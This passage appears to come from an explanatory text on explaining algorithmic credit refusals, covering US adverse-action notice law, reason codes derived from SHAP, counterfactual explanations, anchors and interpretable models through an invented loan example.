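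In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a policy statement, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these requirements to complex models. The agency publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, but it warned lenders not to tick the closest item if it isn't the real reason. For example, if a model refused somebody because of her profession, it would probably be unlawful to give the reason as "insufficient projected income", even if the lender thought the profession mattered because of future income. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

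A lender must name the actual factor even if it will surprise the applicant, but doesn't have to explain how the factor relates to credit risk. American applicants can therefore expect less than CK in one respect, since the lender may only have to list the factors without explaining how it used them.

In an earlier statement, Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty as other lenders. It withdrew that circular in May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from an act of Congress and Regulation B. The CFPB states in Circular 2023-03 that its circulars impose no legal requirements of their own. If the agency no longer stands behind Circular 2023-03 either, lenders can't rely on its reading of cases such as the shopping example, and a court might read the law differently, but lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons.

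A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a decision relies on a credit score from a consumer report. The applicant must receive the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four, in order of their effect. This resembles an attribution list without the numbers. However, under the commentary on Regulation B, naming the factors behind a credit score does not replace giving the reasons for the refusal.

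### From shares to reason codes

To turn an attribution list into such a notice, a lender can keep the features that raised the predicted probability of default and combine those that describe the same thing, such as six monthly card bills. It then ranks them, keeps the first few, and replaces each with a standard phrase called a reason code. For the refused applicant, "debt +0.30, missed payment +0.40" becomes:

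1. recent missed payment
2. high debt

The requirement to name factors "actually considered or scored" should affect how the lender computes the shares. Unlike independent replacement, conditioning can give a share to a feature that the model never uses, and the notice would then give the applicant a false reason.

The lender must also choose a reference input. For scoring systems, the commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods and describes two. One identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. With an opaque model, the lender could compute SHAP values against the same groups. The table shows this calculation for the 100 applicants used earlier, of whom 60 had neither problem, 20 had only high debt, 10 had only a missed payment and 10 had both.

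| Reference group | Debt | Missed payment | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 10 successful applicants closest to the threshold, at 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | high debt |
| the 30 successful applicants with one problem | 0.17 | 0.40 | missed payment |
| all 100 applicants | 0.23 | 0.36 | missed payment |

The first two rows both seem fair readings of "only just passed". But in the first row, the missed payment gets no share because everyone in the reference group has one too, so it would not appear in the notice. If the bank had recorded it by mistake, the applicant wouldn't learn that the mistake had led the bank to refuse her the loan. The 2023 circular mentions correcting lenders' mistakes as one purpose of these notices, and this notice wouldn't serve that purpose. The order of the reasons can also change when the lender retrains its model.

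Even when the notice gives both reasons, it doesn't answer the applicant's main question, which is whether she has to fix one problem or both. Fixing one is enough under model A but not under model B, and the same notice is accurate for both models. The notice seems to satisfy American law, since the lender has named the principal factors and doesn't have to tell her what would be enough for approval.

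### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. The court in CK's case suggested an option close to this.

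For the loan model, the task is to find the input x' that

minimises d(x, x'), subject to f(x') < 0.35

Here x is the applicant's file, f is the model, and d measures how much the file must change. If each yes/no feature counts as one change, model A has two nearest solutions. Clearing the debt gives a prediction of 0.30, and removing the missed payment gives 0.20. Model B has only one solution, which changes both features. The lender can therefore distinguish the two models by adding a sentence to its notice. Under model A, the sentence would read, "If either problem had been absent and the rest of your file unchanged, we would have approved the loan."

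Wachter and colleagues combined the two aims in one expression, which is easier to minimise for some models:

λ × (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The target output is y', and λ sets how much missing the target matters. The program minimises the formula's value. If the target is 0.30 and λ = 1, leaving the file unchanged gives (0.80 − 0.30)² = 0.25, while any change gives at least 1, so the program would recommend doing nothing. It therefore raises λ until the prediction comes close enough to the target. With λ = 10, leaving the file unchanged gives 2.5, clearing the debt gives 1.0, and removing the missed payment gives 1.1. Removing the missed payment comes second only because the formula penalises its prediction of 0.20 for missing the target, even though 0.20 is better for the applicant than 0.30. For a lender with a fixed threshold, the first formula describes the task better.

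With amounts of money, the distance has to make different features comparable. Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median. Suppose another applicant has a prediction of 0.41, each 1,000 of debt adds 0.01, and each 1,000 of income subtracts 0.015. She could get below 0.35 by paying off slightly more than 6,000 of debt or earning slightly more than 4,000 extra. If the median absolute deviation is 10,000 for debt and 5,000 for income, the distances are about 0.6 and 0.8, and the program recommends paying off debt. But the deviations measure how much people differ from one another. If she has no savings and an offer of a better-paid job, the recommendation would be wrong for her.

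This method answers the applicant's question by running the model, so the answer is exact for the change described. It also reveals little about the rest of the model, which should make it easier for a lender to accept. But many changes are often possible, and whoever selects one decides what the applicant hears about. A lender that mentions only the debt doesn't tell the applicant that correcting the missed payment would also have been enough. Showing several different options reduces this problem but makes the letter longer.

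Some changes are also impossible. An applicant can't undo a missed payment, though she can dispute one that was recorded by mistake. To find recourse, meaning something she can do to get a different decision, the program should consider only changes she can make. It also has to account for side effects. If she empties her savings account to clear the debt, and the model uses savings, another part of her file changes too.

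A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee approval, because the bank may retrain the model or lower its threshold while the applicant is paying off the debt. If the threshold falls to 0.25, her new prediction of 0.30 will no longer be good enough. The bank could commit to honouring its advice for a stated period, but it would then bear the risk that she has changed the prediction without becoming more likely to repay, as in the earlier example of borrowers who had lost their jobs.

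### Rules for a stated region

An anchor is a rule that is sufficient for the decision in nearly all the cases it covers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had introduced LIME, proposed the method in *Anchors* (2018). It rates a rule by two numbers:

precision = share of the cases matching the rule that get the same decision

coverage = share of all cases that match the rule

The program searches for a rule that fits the applicant and has a precision above some limit, such as 95%, and gives priority to rules that cover more applicants. Among the 100 applicants, model A refuses 10 of the 30 with high debt, so the rule "high debt" has a precision of 33%, while the rule "missed payment" has a precision of 50%. Only "high debt and a missed payment" reaches 100%, and it covers 10% of applicants. Model B refuses everyone with high debt, so the shorter rule "high debt" is enough and covers 30%.

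| Explanation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | debt +0.30, missed payment +0.40 | debt +0.30, missed payment +0.40 |
| reason codes | missed payment, high debt | missed payment, high debt |
| counterfactual | remove either problem | remove both problems |
| anchor | high debt and a missed payment lead to refusal | high debt leads to refusal |

Unlike an attribution list, an anchor specifies which cases it applies to. Under model B, another applicant with high debt can use the same rule to predict that the lender will refuse him too. This makes anchors useful to loan officers and auditors, who deal with many cases.

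Anchors are less useful to someone who wants a different decision, because they don't establish what the model would decide in cases outside the rule. The anchor for model B doesn't mention the missed payment, because the debt alone is enough for a refusal. The applicant might conclude that clearing the debt would get her the loan, but the missed payment alone is also enough for a refusal.

The precision also depends on which cases the program tests. With a large model, it can test only a sample, and a rule with 95% precision may fail for the kind of applicant who relies on it. An applicant close to the threshold may need a long rule that covers hardly anyone else. For sufficiently complex models, both anchors that allow exceptions and arbitrary counterfactuals can be uninformative in the sense used by Günther and colleagues.

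### Models that people can read

A lender could avoid most of these difficulties by using a model that doesn't need a separate explanation. Rudin (2019) makes this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that an explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which.

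This argument works best against simple formulas that imitate a model, such as LIME's. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which only gives one real output of the model. But auditing a model requires more than a few outputs, and a readable model has a large advantage for that purpose. With a short scorecard, a bank can show an auditor every rule, and an applicant can check her own points.

Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. In one of her examples, a list of three rules based only on age, sex and number of prior offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used by courts there. She also argues more generally that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them may well be simple enough to read. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since all the accurate models could be complicated.

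The usual defense of complex models is that they find patterns simple ones miss. This is hard to dispute for images and text, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself, and a short formula using pixels would classify photographs badly. The argument is weaker for loan files, because their columns, such as debt and income, already mean something.

Recent comparisons on tables of data give each side some support. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. After carefully tuning every model, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The additive models used curves instead of straight lines, and a reader can see each feature's effect on the prediction in a single graph.

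*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 51 datasets, is less favourable to readable models. It included one readable method, the explainable boosting machine, which adds up curves and a limited number of terms for pairs of features. It ranked below the best boosted trees and neural networks, and ordinary linear models did much worse. But a ranking mainly shows how often one method beats another, and the differences in accuracy can be small, so the two results are compatible. Readable models can come close to the best opaque ones on many datasets and still lose to them more often than not.

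In the loan example, a scorecard that only adds points can't represent the interaction in model A. An explainable boosting machine can include a separate term for that pair of features and display it as a small table. With hundreds of such terms, though, the model would be about as hard to follow as a forest.

A readable model doesn't automatically satisfy the law, either. If a bank sends an applicant a scorecard with 57 rows, a European court might still find that this isn't a concise explanation, and American law still requires the bank to select the principal reasons. Readability makes both requirements easier to meet, since the points that explain the refusal are the ones that produced it. But it doesn't show why people default, and readable models can disagree about individual applicants too, as the logistic regressions of Watson-Daniels and colleagues did.

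A lender can estimate what it would lose by choosing the readable model. In the invented example, a repaid loan earns 35 and a default costs 65, so replacing one default with one repaid loan gains 100. Suppose the lender tests both models on 10,000 past applications with known outcomes. Both approve the same number, but the opaque model's approvals include 20 fewer defaults. The opaque model then earns 2,000 more, or 0.20 per application, which might not cover the cost of producing and checking its explanations. With 500 fewer defaults, the gain would be 50,000, which would be a serious reason to keep the opaque model. The lender could then send each refused applicant the principal reasons and the changes that would have led to approval.
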